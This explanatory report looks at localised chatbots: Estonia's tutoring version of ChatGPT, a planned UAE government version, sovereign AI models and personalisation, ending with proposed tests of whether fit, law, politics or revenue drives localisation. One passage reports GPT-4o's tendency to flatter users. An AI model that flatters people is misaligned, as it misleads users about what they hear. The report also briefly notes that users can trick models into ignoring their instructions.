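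Anthropic ran an earlier exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI and voted on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

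### Estonia's version for students

Estonia's version of ChatGPT differs from the standard one mainly in how it teaches. Apolitical's *AI Leap* gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Standard ChatGPT writes a polished essay, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for testing whether it behaves like a good tutor.

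Other changes are small but matter in an emergency. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the head of the programme says that a student in trouble needs to hear about the 112 emergency line and Estonian youth services, not 911. The Estonian Language Institute is also helping to improve how well the models handle Estonian, which has about a million speakers.

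Estonia's pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. The state and private partners split the €4 million budget equally. That is about €160 per person, for a programme that also includes teacher training and research. Students were due to start in September 2025, but Estonia first had to change its law to allow AI applications in formal teaching, so they got access in late January 2026.

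By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week, less than a fifth of all eligible students. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the deployment "reaches over 20,000 students", but according to Fintech Baltic, Estonia's education minister said about half of the 20,000 were using it. OpenAI was probably counting students with access.

The programme's head anticipated this problem. In ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, he asked why anyone with a device that answers everything would choose a model "that asks you annoying questions instead". In early tests with about 900 students, many liked being asked questions. Even if most students valued the app's answers less than ordinary ChatGPT's, it could still achieve the ministry's aim, which is for students to learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford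 University and OpenAI are testing the app's effect on learning in a randomised trial, with results due in 2026.

A ministry official told The Innovator that Estonia had started negotiating with the French company Mistral, but that Mistral's product wasn't ready. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on students' data. This protects students' privacy but prevents the shared models from learning from how Estonian students use them.

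A national version doesn't give Estonia full control either. In June 2026, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics finished a risk assessment commissioned by AI Leap, the foundation that runs the programme. The centre identified 12 risks, including that an app controlled by a foreign company could convey values that conflict with Estonia's and that the supplier could raise its prices. But it also warned that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure could be worse and less secure.

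The original plan was to add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers to the programme in 2026, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme expanded to vocational and basic schools in September, although basic-school pupils don't have access to the app yet.

### The UAE's version for its government

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the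 UAE hoped the chatbot would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The public would keep the global version of ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. So the government's version could follow an official line without changing what other residents read, at least while only officials use it. If it later answered the public's questions about government services, residents could get the official line without choosing it.

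OpenAI is fine-tuning an existing model because training a new one for each country would cost too much. Fine-tuning can make better use of the Arabic already in a model's training data, but it enforces restrictions less reliably because a model's answers vary and users can sometimes trick it into ignoring its instructions. Albergotti also points out that people in countries with strict censorship could switch to models they download and run on their own devices.

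Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has since expanded its work with OpenAI, signing four agreements in November 2026 on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate wants a government that AI can work with directly, and its first pilot is in food imports, where AI will help with regulatory checks and officials will make the final decisions. Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that the aim is to cut processing from days to minutes. It's unclear whether these services use the version that Albergotti described.

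### What other countries are buying and building

Both projects belong to a wider sales effort. OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and help building data centres. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The company initially aimed for ten projects. By May 2026, its education programme alone included Estonia, Greece, a group of Italian universities, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the UAE, Jordan and Singapore.

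The early results mostly measure use. In Jordan, more than a million students have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one a day each, and nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators reported higher productivity. These figures suggest people find ChatGPT helpful, but none compares a localised version with the ordinary one, so they don't show what localisation added.

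Other countries are paying for models of their own. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes a government-sponsored competition in South Korea to build the best domestic model, and mentions an Arabic model from Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The UAE is adapting ChatGPT, but its AI university and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 have also developed an Arabic model, Jais 3 (Arafa, 2026, *Talking your language*). The Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries, so its developers can spread their costs over far more people than live in the UAE.

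Better answers are one goal among several. Gordon finds that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, that governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local AI industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier could cut them off. A country with that fear might reasonably pay for a model that its residents like slightly less than ChatGPT, much as it might pay for a grain reserve.

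A national or regional model can be inexpensive. The Hong Kong company Votee AI says it trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000, or about a third of a cent for each of the world's around 80 million Cantonese speakers. If each user gained $5 from a better fit, 50,000 users would justify the cost of training the model, though not of running it. A new leading model costs far more, but Votee's founder argues that governments don't need the most powerful models.

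Starting from a downloadable model can also keep the cost down. Humain took a related approach and had MiniMax, a Chinese developer, build its Arabic model. The starting model can carry its maker's restrictions, but a company that has the weights can try to remove them. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. OpenAI's localisation policy depends on OpenAI controlling the model, whereas nobody can require the users of a downloaded model to disclose what they have removed or added.

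### Memory, instructions and personalities

OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and cited this as a reason for investing in personalisation. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, let it remember details from past conversations, or pick a ready-made personality. These features add little to the cost of serving each new user. The personalities resemble the small menu of fixed versions discussed earlier, but each can be a set of instructions to the same model, so adding another is inexpensive.

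Keeping separate models is more expensive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now had some of the qualities people liked in it.

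With that many users, 0.1% is probably several hundred thousand people, and the figure understates demand because people on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o. In the earlier example, where a version costs $100,000 and each person who wants it gains $5, 20,000 people are enough to justify keeping it. So either keeping an old model costs much more than $100,000, which is likely if it needs its own servers and safety testing, or OpenAI had other reasons for retiring it. One may have been the model's tendency to flatter users, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too agreeable.

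The episode also shows a weakness in surveys of what users want. People who compare two answers side by side haven't spent months talking with either model. Someone who has grown used to a model may lose something when it disappears, even if the replacement gives better answers.

### Fit, law, politics or money?

OpenAI and Anthropic combine a fixed core with adjustable layers. According to welfare theory, this is roughly the right design if people mostly disagree about style. But it would also suit a company that only wanted to obey local laws, win government contracts and avoid training dozens of models.

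The choice of countries is hard to explain by fit alone. Estonian has about a million speakers, while hundreds of millions of people speak other languages that models handle poorly. But Estonia is small and has well-organised schools, which makes it a sensible place for a pilot, so its selection isn't strong evidence of another motive. The UAE has commercial ties to OpenAI that most countries lack. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. Albergotti reports that OpenAI's chief executive was seeking a further $50 billion when the two sides were discussing the new version.

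Companies and governments could publish data that would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit | Residents prefer their version where its answers differ from the global model's | Blind comparisons by residents, with both models answering in the same language |
| Law | Differences appear only on topics the law covers, and change when the law changes | Counts of disclosure notices by country and topic |
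| Politics | The version follows the government even where most residents disagree | Anonymous ratings of political answers by a random sample of residents |
| Revenue | The most valuable customers get versions first, however well the global model already suits them | Contract values, and users' satisfaction before localisation |
| Engineering cost | Companies offer more versions as tuning gets cheaper | The cost and release date of each version |

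The last test can be fairly precise. If people's preferences lie on one scale and a developer chooses how many versions to make in order to maximise welfare, halving the cost of each version should raise the number of versions by about 40%. If the cost halved and the number of national versions stayed the same, law or politics would better explain that number.

Usage figures can't show whether a national version serves people better than a global model. A teacher may use a national version every day because the ministry pays for it, and a student may avoid one that would teach her more. Randomly assigning people to the national version or the global model, both free and in the local language, would help in both cases. Researchers would then have to measure what people learned or achieved, as well as how much they liked the answers.

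People may keep using a personalised product because it suits them or because they lack alternatives, and it is hard to tell which. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. But someone whose chatbot has remembered two years of conversations would have to start again with a competitor, so she might stay even if she liked the competitor's answers better. A company could test this by letting a random group of users take their saved memories to a rival service. If few left, the product probably suits them, and if many did, they had been staying to keep their memories.
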